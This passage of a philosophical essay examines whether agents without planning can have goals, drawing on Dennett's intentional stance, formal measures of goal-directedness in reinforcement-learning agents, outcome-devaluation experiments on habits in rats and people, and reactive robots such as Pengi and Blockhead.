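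Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a model-free agent can neither explain its actions nor easily follow an instruction such as "do not lie". Engineers can give it a "shield", a component that blocks forbidden actions, often by using a model of the world. They suggest that the shield could count as a second cognitive system inside the agent. But an agent that includes such a model looks ahead, so it no longer shows that intent can exist without a model.

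### Whose purpose, and when?

One objection is that the purpose belongs to the engineer, who wrote the reward function that Ashton and Franklin treat as the learner's desire. But a desire can have its source outside an animal and still be the animal's own. Rats did not choose to like sugar, yet the desire for it is theirs rather than evolution's. A more serious problem is that the desire may no longer be in the learner when it acts. A rat's desire is present in the rat and can change with thirst. The reward function may have been part of the training program only, in which case the finished table contains its results but not the function itself. It is then hard to identify anything in the trained learner as the desire.

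The view may also seem to count too many things as agents. Butlin's conditions exclude AlexNet and the thermostat, but a table of three numbers can still meet them. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require more even for what they call a minimal notion of agency, including action grounded in beliefs and desires and a world model from which coherent action follows. Butlin can reply that agency takes a range of forms, and that planning and reflecting on one's motives belong to more demanding ones. That seems fair as long as nobody infers that every agent acts intentionally. Ashton and Franklin can't use this reply, because they claim that the learner has intent.

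The hardest objection is that what shaped a behaviour in the past may not be its purpose now. Philosophers imagine a "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that the replica would not be an agent at first, although it would reach for a glass of water just as the original does. Few people will find this obvious. A more realistic version of the problem arises in software, where engineers can copy a finished table to a second machine that has never learned anything. Butlin applies his account to particular running systems, not to their algorithms, so it is unclear whether the second machine has a goal or merely makes the same moves as one that does.

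The driver's wrong turning shows that a habit's history can also mislead us about what an agent is trying to do. On the evening when she means to stop at the pharmacy, her habit has the same history as on any other evening. Turning there tends to get her home, and she turns there because it has so often done so. By Wright's formula, she turns for the sake of getting home. That describes the habit's function well, but she was trying to get to the pharmacy that evening. The table learner with its learning switched off cannot make this kind of mistake, because it has no other purpose for its habit to interfere with.

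## The view that goals are read from patterns of behaviour

Anyone who watched the driver for another minute on the evening of the pharmacy trip would see her notice her mistake and turn round. Dennett thought that such facts about behaviour determine an agent's goals, regardless of its history or what goes on inside it.

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. From the intentional stance, we work out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have in its position, and predict that it will act rationally on them. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from its circuits, but a strong player can often do so by assuming that the program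 wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". In Dennett's example, we could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to, but this tells us nothing new. If we suppose that a driver wants to get home, we can also predict that she will take her usual turning, choose another route if the road is flooded, and ring a garage if the car breaks down. Her goal explains the usual turn even if she is thinking about tomorrow's meeting. A wrong turn is one failed prediction among many successful ones.

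On this view, planning matters only because of the behaviour it makes possible. The planner in the maze goes right as soon as it hears that the cheese is bad, and an observer who keeps track of its goal can predict this. If some other mechanism produced the same behaviour in every situation, an agent with that mechanism would have the same goals.

### When to stop attributing goals

Heyes, who later worked with Dickinson on tests of intentional action, complained in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology* (1987) that Dennett gave no workable rule for when not to take the intentional stance. Dennett advised taking it towards systems shaped by a selection process, since these are likely to be well designed, but advised against it wherever a mechanical explanation is available. The two pieces of advice conflict over bees that carry their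 dead out of the hive. Natural selection shaped this behaviour, so we might say that a bee believes the corpse is a health hazard. But the bees are responding to oleic acid from the corpse, and here Dennett preferred the chemical explanation.

Heyes also pointed out that an attribution can survive almost any result. Suppose we daub a live bee with oleic acid and her sisters carry her out. Someone who thinks the sisters were protecting the hive can add that they believed she was dead, just as a behaviourist can rescue a theory by adding another feature of the situation. Dennett chose between such accounts by assuming that animals are rational, but Heyes thought he had left "rational" so vague that the assumption was "made of rubber".

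Dennett insisted, correctly, that the question is empirical, because rival attributions lead to different predictions. The extra belief about the daubed bee could itself be tested. But if we have to add a new belief for every new result, the beliefs no longer help us to predict anything. We could therefore make Heyes's complaint precise by measuring how much an attribution helps us to predict behaviour.

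### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, such as 10 for cheese and 6 for water. They then need a model of how an agent with this goal would behave, without assuming that it always succeeds. Of all the policies that achieve a given average utility, they choose the most random one, so that the model assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. For a single choice in the maze, this gives

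P(left) = e^(10β) / (e^(10β) + e^(6β))

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better outcome. At β = 0 it is equally likely to pick either one, and when β is large it goes left almost every time. The observer uses the β that best fits the behaviour.

Suppose an agent makes ten trips and goes left on nine of them. The best fit is β ≈ 0.55, which gives left a probability of 0.9. The log-likelihood of the ten choices is 10 × ln 0.5, or −6.93, if we predict by chance, and 9 × ln 0.9 + ln 0.1, or −3.25, if we predict from the goal. The difference is 3.68 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or about 0.37 per choice, so the ten choices are about 40 times as probable under the goal as under chance.

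This agrees with MacDermott and colleagues' definition, as long as each trip is a separate episode. Their score adds up the gains within an episode and averages over episodes, so ten one-choice trips score 0.37, while one episode with ten such choices scores 3.68. In their example, a mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19. A mouse that always does so scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

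A high score does not show that the agent likes the outcome. If the agent had gone right nine times out of ten, the best β would have been negative and the score for cheese would still have been 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the agent's results are accidental, and they note that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

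While the cheese is good, the planner and the table learner both go left every time and both score 0.69. Now suppose the table learner has stopped learning, and we watch each agent for ten trips before and ten trips after we announce that the cheese is worthless. The planner switches to the right and the table learner does not. Their scores over all twenty trips depend on which goal we have in mind:

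| | Score for getting whatever is worth more at the time | Score for getting cheese, whatever it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.69 | 0 |
| Table learner, no longer learning | about 0.02 | 0.69 |

The verdict depends on which situations we test and which outcomes we count. If we never spoil the cheese, we find no difference between the agents. If we spoil it but count only cheese, the table learner looks like the one with a goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge both dependencies. They add that any agent whose choices are fixed gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly the movements it makes. They therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little.

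### Changing what an action does

The other formal version depends on how a system would respond to a change in its situation. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water well, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

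In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. Because of ice, it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter makes the mouse slip three times out of four, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this should now go left. A further experiment can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. A mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adapting to the ice if the experimenter gives it cheese wherever it ends up, which would indicate that it had been trying to reach the right-hand square only to get the cheese.

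A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool it. However, its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy once learning has stopped.

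We can test this definition in the maze by making the left path lead to an empty room. A table learner that is still learning goes left once, halves its entry for left from 9 to 4.5, and then goes right. If its learning is switched off, it goes left every time. On this definition, the table learner stops being an agent when its learning is switched off, even though this changes none of the numbers in its table. Butlin held that it is still an agent, because it is enough that the right kind of learning produced the table.

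Even while it is still learning, a system may adapt to some changes and not others. If the cheese and the water change places, a greedy learner's entry for left sinks from 9 towards 5.4, the value of a trip to the water. It never drops below the entry for right, which is also 5.4, so the learner never goes right, where the cheese now is. This makes a yes-or-no definition of an agent look too coarse, and MacDermott and colleagues prefer a score partly for that reason. But the definition captures something the score can miss, since a system trying to get cheese should respond when its usual way of getting it stops working.

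### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is a test case for views of this kind. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins as the present one has and prints the next line. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. On Dennett's definition, though, it seems to have goals, because if its lines are those of someone selling a car, we can predict them by supposing that it wants to sell the car.

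Dennett argued that no machine could store replies for every sensible conversation. If there were 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, 20 turns would allow 10^60 conversations, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A real machine that converses well must therefore work out its replies from much less stored material.

This answer doesn't help in a small world. A table that lists "left" for good cheese and "right" for bad cheese would match the planner's moves in the maze both before and after the announcement. A follower of Dennett could say that so little behaviour is hardly "voluminously" predictable, but then the planner in this maze has no better claim to a goal than the table. To tell the two apart, we would have to add situations for which the table has no entry, such as a third room, and see which agent copes.

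List suggests treating success in prediction as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. In the same way, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but does not give them the ability. We could then open Block's machine, find the stored conversations and withdraw our verdict that it is an agent. What goes on inside a system would therefore matter to whether it is an agent, which Dennett's definition denied.

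### What the behaviour leaves open

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their cases is a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so the mouse scores zero for goal-directedness towards cheese however it moves. That seems right if the mouse is wandering, but wrong if it is searching for cheese, like the woman who looks in a drawer for keys that her husband has moved. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, not the lack of a goal.

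In another case, two mice compete for the same cheese and one walks away. It may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

The most general objection to this view is that behaviour fits too many goals. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. We can rule out some of these by swapping the piece for another or feeding the mouse beforehand, but we can always describe the goal in finer detail. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They computed the best policy for crossing a small grid to a goal beside a cliff, then scored how well its actual reward predicted its behaviour. When they widened the goal region from one square to four squares per side, the score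 fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies now did well. When they instead let a neural network search for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed above 30. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal region, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behaviour better.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score describes only how well a system fits an observer's model. But the observer doesn't decide whether it fits, since anyone who chose the same outcomes and ran the same tests would get the same score. People's goals are also partly vague. The driver might not be able to say whether she wants to be at home or just out of the car, but she still doesn't want to be at the office. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

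They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's connections which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted points into classes and a better method of inspection might have succeeded.

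In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that an observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions. Suppose a medical system chooses whichever of two treatments it expects to work best, and knows how well each works in ordinary patients. Treatment A succeeds in two out of five and treatment B in three out of five. The system must then treat patients who are taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. In their example, two models of the disease fit all the ordinary results exactly. Under the first model, A would succeed in one in five of the new patients and B in four in five. Under the second, A would succeed in four in five and B in two in five. We cannot tell which model the system has learned, however many ordinary cases we watch, so we cannot predict which treatment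 it will choose for the new patients.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a choice. This is easier when the new condition was already common in the observed cases. In the medical example, the observer can rule out neither treatment.

Dennett held that if two sets of beliefs and desires predict a system equally well, there need be no further fact about which is right. That is plausible if the two would agree in every possible situation, but the two models of the disease agree only about ordinary patients. The patterns that fix an agent's beliefs and goals must therefore include what it would do in situations nobody has tried. The planner and the table learner already differed in what they would do in such situations while both were still going left for good cheese, and anyone could have discovered this by reading the table.

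## Do habits keep their goals? Experiments on animals and people

An experimenter cannot read a rat's stored values as she could read the table learner's, so she must use tests such as outcome devaluation. The results matter most for acts that have become habitual. If a well-practised act still depends on wanting its outcome, habit is just a quick way of pursuing a represented goal, and Davidson's followers can explain it. If it doesn't, habits may have a purpose without a represented goal, or no purpose at all.

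### Spoiling the reward

Butterfill's *Lecture 16* describes the usual outcome-devaluation procedure. A rat learns that pressing a lever brings sucrose. The experimenter then moves the rat to another chamber and uses poison to turn it against sucrose. The rat is then returned to the lever, but pressing it now does nothing.

The lever must deliver nothing in the last step, or the test would fail. If it still delivered sucrose, the rat could press, taste the sucrose and press less the next time. The table learner can do that too, as it did when it turned away from the worthless cheese after three trips. When the lever delivers nothing, the rat cannot learn that pressing now has a bad result. It can press less from the start only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever brings sucrose and that sucrose is now bad. Unrewarded pressing declines anyway, so the experimenter also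 needs a comparison group.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in a second. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the other group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the first group pressed less. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and a later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general effect of illness can't explain the result. The groups differed only in whether pressing had earned the food they now had an aversion to.

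In 1982 Adams reported that this sensitivity could disappear with practice. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less once the food had become aversive, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as before. The overtrained rats' pressing was therefore a habit in the strict sense, similar to the table learner's entry, which stayed at 9 after the cheese became worthless.

Long training may change one of an animal's acts and leave the others as they were. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* (2021), mice pressed a lever, checked for the reward and licked it. After long training, their lever-pressing no longer depended on the value of the reward, but their checking and licking still did. Lever-pressing alone therefore doesn't show that such a mouse is a reactive agent.

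### Wanting has to be learned

The planner in the maze changed course as soon as we told it about the cheese. A rat has to find out for itself that a food has changed in value, as the thirsty rats did with sugar water. Bernard Balleine found the same pattern in rats that learned to press for food while hungry. When tested well fed, they pressed less only if they had already eaten that food while well fed. In a 1991 experiment by Balleine and Dickinson, even poisoning rats did not reduce their pressing until they had come into contact with the food again after the illness.

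Dickinson and Balleine called this process incentive learning. It suggests that a rat stores a value for the food, like the 10 for cheese in the planner's model, and that a change in the rat's bodily state does not change this value until the rat experiences the food in that new state. The rat still needs much less experience than the table learner, because it can taste the food anywhere and then press less, whereas the table learner has to go left again and get the bad cheese there.

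Butterfill uses incentive learning to argue that some actions involve no intention. He distinguishes preferences, which change with learning, from states such as hunger, thirst and disgust, which learning does not readily change. On his account, these bodily states directly influence only the animal's responses to something in front of it. When a rat enters the feeding compartment because it is thirsty and sucrose is there, he thinks that it is acting but that its preferences and intentions play no part. The argument depends on counting the rat's entry as an action. Someone who thinks every action involves an intention could reply that it is more like salivating.

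### What turns an act into a habit

In 1985 Dickinson argued that habits develop with long training because the animal no longer experiences how its rewards vary with its behaviour. A rat that presses a lever fast and steadily all day doesn't find out what would happen to its rewards if it stopped.

By changing the schedule of reward, experimenters can separate the effect of practice from the effect of how much reward depends on the rate of pressing. On one kind of schedule, a reward becomes available about once a minute and waits for the next press, so a rat that presses 60 times a minute gets hardly more than one that presses 10 times. On another kind, one press in 20 is rewarded on average, so the first rat gets three rewards a minute and the second gets one every two minutes. Pressing tends to remain more sensitive to devaluation of the reward on the second kind of schedule.

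A 2011 study by Ulrike Klossek and colleagues supports the same idea. Young children learned two actions, each of which played a different video clip. One group could choose between the actions during training, while the other had only one action available at a time. The experimenters made sure that both groups performed each action equally often, then showed one clip until the children were tired of it. When both actions were available, the children who had been able to choose during training preferred the action that played the other clip. The others performed both actions equally often.

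Other results confirm that practice is not the only factor. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), each trial began when a lever slid into the chamber. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but became insensitive within six sessions. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) describes learning that starts out insensitive, which does not fit the usual account in which a purposeful act gradually becomes a habit.

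If Dickinson is right, a rat with a habit may want the food as much as ever but no longer believe that pressing the lever produces it. Its pressing then fails what Heyes and Dickinson call the belief condition, and a change in its desire for the food does not change its pressing because no belief connects that desire to the lever.

### Two systems and their uncertainty

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an influential theory in which the animal keeps its knowledge. They suggested that the brain contains both a model-based and a model-free system, and that the less uncertain of the two controls each act. The model-based system makes good use of limited experience, because a single discovery about the food affects every prediction that involves it. But working through long chains of consequences is laborious, so the system has to take short cuts, and these leave errors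 that practice doesn't remove. The model-free system is unreliable at first, because information about rewards has to pass back through its stored values one step at a time, but these values become accurate after long practice in a stable world.

Suppose that after n trials the model-based system has an uncertainty of 1 + 4/n, where the 1 stands for errors from shortcuts, and the model-free system has an uncertainty of 16/n. After 4 trials the uncertainties are 2 and 4, so the model-based system is in control. They are equal after 12 trials. After 48 trials they are about 1.08 and 0.33, and the act has become a habit. If someone now spoils the food, the model-free value is wrong, but its uncertainty remains low because the animal has not yet pressed the lever and received bad food, so the model-free system stays in control.

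The theory explains why licking and checking might remain sensitive when lever-pressing does not. Those actions come closer to the reward, so predicting their results takes fewer steps and fewer shortcuts. The theory can also explain why habits form later when two actions earn different rewards, since the model-free system then has more values to learn.

In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, the animal instead plans only when a more accurate estimate is worth the time it takes. The paper tests this model on a simulated rat that presses a lever and enters a food compartment for a reward of 1, which then changes to −1. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) uses one model to simulate devaluation after 1 to 40 training sessions. If such different models can all account for the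 effect of overtraining, the effect alone is not strong evidence that habits are model-free values or that two systems compete.

### Looking for habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty reported the effect of overtraining in people. Participants spent either one day or three pressing keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but those with three days kept pressing.

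Later attempts failed to confirm this. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failures to induce habits in 2018, two of them in experiments very like Tricomi's. A multi-laboratory study led by Eva Pool and a close replication by Rani Gera and colleagues also found that longer training made no difference. But in both studies, most participants did not adjust their pressing much after either amount of training. Both teams suggested that a single day of training had been enough to form a habit.

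In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these participants still wanted the food. People who are full know they will be hungry again, and the participants didn't have to eat their winnings immediately. In an earlier experiment, smokers who had just smoked kept working for cigarettes because they could save them for later.

To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. They analysed data from 107 students, who pressed one key for pictures of diamonds and another for pictures of gold bars. Each picture added the same amount to their pay. One group practised for two blocks on a single day and the other for 12 blocks over three days. The researchers then told the students that one of the two outcomes would now cost them money. In the test, key presses no longer produced pictures. Both groups pressed much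 less for the outcome that now cost money, and longer training did not significantly weaken the effect. The researchers also used a statistical procedure to sort participants into a more and a less sensitive group. The more sensitive group included 40 of the 52 students with long training (77 per cent) but only 31 of the 55 with short training (56 per cent), so practice had, if anything, made people less habitual.

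Before the test began, the less sensitive students also tended to rate the spoiled outcome as more pleasant. Some had apparently misunderstood the message. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much a student's behaviour changed was only 0.32, so it leaves most of the differences between students unexplained. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed Pool's and Gera's data, they found weaker correlations in the same direction.

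The sorting was also flawed because the score depended on how fast people pressed to begin with. It was calculated as the change in pressing for the good outcome minus the change in pressing for the spoiled one. Someone who pressed twice a second for each and then stopped pressing for the spoiled outcome would score 0 − (−2), or 2. Someone who pressed once every ten seconds and stopped just as completely would score only 0.1 and look like a person with a habit. As a result, some participants who never pressed for the spoiled outcome in the test ended up in the "insensitive" group.

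One possible objection is that a written warning invites people to think about what they are doing, while a full stomach does not. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues answer that the tasks that have shown an effect of training on people's habits also used explicit instructions. But they did not include a group who ate until they were full, as in the original method, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the change of method mattered.

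### When pressing stops paying

Another way to look for habits is to leave the reward as good as it was and change whether the act brings it. In contingency degradation, the experimenter weakens or reverses the connection between the act and the reward, as an omission schedule does in an extreme form. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, measured the connection by

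ΔP = P(reward if you press) − P(reward if you don't press)

During training, participants in their experiments had a 0.6 probability of winning coins in any second in which they pressed and no chance otherwise, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, the probability was still 0.6 if they pressed but rose to 0.9 if they didn't. This made ΔP −0.3, and pressing in any second reduced the expected reward for that second by a third.

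In the largest of the three experiments, 147 students practised with one shape on the screen for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for six. During training, they pressed in 91 per cent of the available seconds with each shape. In the test, this fell to 40 per cent with the heavily practised shape and 38 per cent with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overtraining had no detectable effect in the two smaller experiments either.

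The students who kept pressing also tended to believe that pressing still produced coins. A false belief and a desire for coins explain their behaviour as well as habit does. Molinero and colleagues raise a related problem about an earlier study, in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder pressed more than other people after the connection had weakened. The difference appeared mainly when ΔP was low but still positive. If pressing has no drawback and still improves the chance of a reward, a person who wants the reward should keep pressing.

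The finding that longer training has no effect does not come only from Vázquez-Millán and colleagues and Molinero and colleagues, two teams at the same university with some authors in common. The groups led by de Wit, Pool and Gera found the same. So far, the evidence suggests that people who can take their time generally adjust well-practised acts to what they want and to what they think the acts will achieve. They may still have formed habits and be overriding them.

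### Half a second to respond

In an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, participants learned which response went with each of four images, either in one session or over four days. Two of the images then required a different response. People who had practised for four days mistakenly gave the old response more often than people who had one session, but only when they had between about 300 and 600 milliseconds to prepare. David Luque and colleagues found a similar effect when they devalued an outcome. Longer training made it harder for people to switch away from the old response if they had at most half a second, but not if they had four seconds.

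These results suggest that practice leaves behind something that works quickly and does not depend on the person's present goal. They also count against applying Dickinson's explanation to these people, since someone who no longer knew what her action brings about could not recover that knowledge by waiting another second. The theory of Daw and his colleagues fits the results better, especially in the version that counts time spent as a disadvantage.

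Hardwick's experiment, however, is only indirect evidence about wanting an outcome, because it changed the correct response but not the value of the outcome. It also required people to replace one response with another, whereas the key-pressing tasks only required them to withhold a response. Yue Du and Adrian Haith found that choosing which response to make becomes habitual more readily than deciding whether to respond. This may be another reason the key-pressing tasks did not reveal habits.

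### Other accounts of habit

Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argued in 2020 that goals drive habitual behaviour. Agnes Moors and colleagues hold a similar view and point out that a process can be goal-directed and still be fast and automatic. On this view, someone short of time may act for a goal using outdated information. The experiments with money and coins partly support them, since people's wants and beliefs predicted some of the behaviour that had looked like habit. If they are right about habits in general, Davidson's followers can explain the driver's ordinary turn by her desire to get home. But it would then be a mistake to match habit with model-free learning, because the table learner's choice does not depend on any present desire for cheese.

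In *Towards a Unitary Approach to Human Action Control*, Hommel and Wiers reject the division between intentional and automatic action. They cite the psychologist Kurt Lewin's observation that someone who has pushed a door handle down thousands of times can push it up just by intending to. They also describe experiments in which people respond faster when the correct response is on the same side as the signal. This advantage, which looks automatic, disappears if people learn which response goes with which signal only after the signal has appeared. The quick response seems to depend on an intention that prepared it in advance.

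That would suit the planning theorists. The driver's settled intention to go home could prepare the turning, so that the junction triggers it without a further intention. Her mistake on the evening of the pharmacy is harder for them to explain, because the intention she had most recently formed should have prepared her to go straight on. One could reply that she still had the goal of getting home, but this reply would not explain Evelyn's slip with the bus.

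Hommel and Wiers also doubt that insensitivity to a reward shows that a person lacks a goal. A smoker who has had enough nicotine may light another cigarette to fit in with friends or to keep up his self-image. This is a sound warning about experiments on people. But they add that even the least motivated act serves the goal of testing predictions about the world. If so, no experiment could find an act without a goal, and Heyes and Dickinson's complaint about sunflowers applies to this claim too.

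Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig (2019) accept that habits exist but deny that they store the value of anything. In their theory, an act becomes habitual because the agent repeats it. We can write H(s,a) for the strength of the habit of taking action a in situation s. Each time the agent takes that action, its strength changes as follows:

new H(s,a) = H(s,a) + α[1 − H(s,a)]

The strengths of the other actions in that situation fall. With α = 0.1, going left 10 times in a row raises that action's strength from 0 to 0.65, and 30 times raises it to 0.96. The formula has no term for reward, so the result is the same whether the room on the left contains good cheese, bad cheese or nothing.

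The usual devaluation test cannot distinguish this kind of habit from a model-free value, because neither responds to the devaluation itself. They would differ if the agent kept receiving the bad food. Each trip to the worthless cheese would lower the table learner's value for going left but strengthen a habit of Miller's kind. In *Habits in Dual Process Models*, Wood, Labrecque and colleagues describe people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema and ate as much when it was stale as when it was fresh, although they said they disliked the stale popcorn. This seems to favour Miller and his colleagues, because a model-free learner eating for the taste should have slowed down after a few bad mouthfuls, unless it learned very slowly. But the cinema-goers may have had other reasons to keep eating, such as having something to do with their hands.

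If habits store no values, we can learn little from experiments on habit about whether the table learner has a goal. Wright's formula also becomes harder to apply to the driver, since she turns at the junction directly because she has turned there so often, and only indirectly because turning gets her home. Her reasons for the early trips then matter more, as they do on Schlosser's account, because without them she would have had no turn to repeat.

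Her explanation of the turn might also be less reliable than Anscombe's approach requires. Wood and colleagues suggest that people can mistake a response that the situation triggered for an expression of their own wishes. But they also think that people can usually inhibit a habit that conflicts with their goals. The experiments under time pressure support this, because the people who made the old response at half a second could make the new one when they had longer. This is the readiness to intervene that Frankfurt attributed to the coasting driver, but it takes time to work. A driver approaching a junction usually has several seconds, so her wrong turn is more likely to be explained by a lack of attention than a lack of time. These experiments did not restrict attention.

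## Can a system without planning do what a planner does?

Everyone in these experiments could plan, even if some of their behaviour was habitual, so the results are little evidence of how far an agent could get without ever planning. How far it could get affects how much the five positions disagree in practice. If pursuing goals flexibly requires planning, a planning theorist and a follower of Dennett would still disagree about the table learner, but rarely about a capable agent, because anything with a rich enough pattern of behaviour would also plan. But if an agent can cope with new obstacles and new goals without working out consequences, the planning theorist must either deny that it acts on purpose or give up the planning requirement.

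### Robots, a penguin and some bees

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built mobile robots with layered control. One had three layers. The lowest steered the robot away from nearby objects. The second made it wander by choosing a new random direction about every ten seconds. The third looked for distant places and overrode the wandering to head for them. All three ran at once, and the lowest kept the robot from hitting things whatever the others did. No part of the robot compared routes before it moved. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look again has little need to remember or predict.

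In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) applied a similar idea to a video game. They accepted that people make and follow plans, but thought that a person is always deciding what to do now, whether or not she has planned ahead. Their program, Pengi, plays Pengo, a game in which the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*).

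Pengi has no model of the maze. Its visual system keeps a few markers on things that matter at the moment, such as the bee chasing the penguin or a block it could kick, and a simple circuit chooses an action based on these markers. The penguin may walk round a block because a bee is in line with the block, and then kick the block at the bee because it is now behind the block. This looks like a two-step plan, but the circuit chooses each action from the markers at that moment.

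Chapman (1989) argued in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that Pengi is not reactive, because the positions of its markers are a kind of memory and it can respond differently to identical sensor readings. Pengi is still not a planner, since nothing in it predicts what a kick will do. Chapman also admitted that Pengi could play only its own game, did not improve with practice and could not recognise some new situations.

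### A response for every situation

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, made a more ambitious proposal. He described a program that is given only a goal and produces a "universal plan", which specifies how to react in each situation the robot might meet. A classical plan is a fixed sequence of steps from one starting point, whereas a robot with a universal plan checks its situation after every step and does what the plan prescribes for it. In Schoppers's example, a baby knocks over the robot's blocks, and the robot carries on from wherever the blocks end up.

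Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that universal plans would be far too big. He imagined a robot with n sensors, each either on or off, which gives 2ⁿ situations. Even if the robot only has to decide whether to act in each situation, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans. Ginsberg then counted the circuits one could build from g logic gates. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans need more than g gates. On his formula, a typical plan for 10 sensors needs about 60 gates, one for 20 sensors about 31,000, and one for 30 sensors about 20 million.

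In block stacking, the number of possible situations grows quickly. A set of n labelled blocks can be lined up in n! ways, and cutting the line at k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps makes k towers. The count is then divided by k! because the order of the towers doesn't matter. Three blocks can form one tower in 6 ways, two towers in 6 ways and three towers in 1 way, for a total of 13. The totals grow as follows.

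| Blocks | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 501 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 |

A table for ten blocks would therefore need nearly 59 million entries, but a very short rule also covers every case. Suppose the robot has to build one tower in a given order. A block counts as settled if it and everything beneath it are already in the right place.

1. If an unsettled block is on top of another block, take the top block off that tower and put it on the table.
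2. Otherwise, put the next block in the order on the growing tower.

The robot repeats this until the tower is complete. No block has to move more than twice, so the robot needs at most 20 moves to build a ten-block tower from any of the 59 million arrangements. If the baby knocks a block off, the rule still applies. The robot never considers what a move will lead to, and it doesn't need to store the arrangements.

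Ginsberg's count is therefore an argument against lookup tables, but not against compact policies. He assumed that every combination of sensor readings is possible, and he counted arbitrary plans, most of which have no pattern that could make them compact. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* makes the same point about the blocks. With N blocks, there are roughly Nᴺ situations, but the size of a universal plan grows only in proportion to N³, because it can use a variable such as "the next block" instead of a separate instruction for each block.

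Chapman wrote a working program, Blockhead, in a day to answer Ginsberg's example of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". Blockhead copies the rightmost stack. To find the bottom of that stack, it puts a marker on a block, moves the marker down to the table, and then jumps it to the right until there are no more blocks. It looks for another block with the same label as the marked one, clears away anything on top of it, and adds it to the copy. Then it moves the marker up one block and copies that block the same way. Chapman ran the program with 45 blocks, which he calculated could be in about 10⁵⁶ configurations. The circuit that chose the actions had 152 gates.

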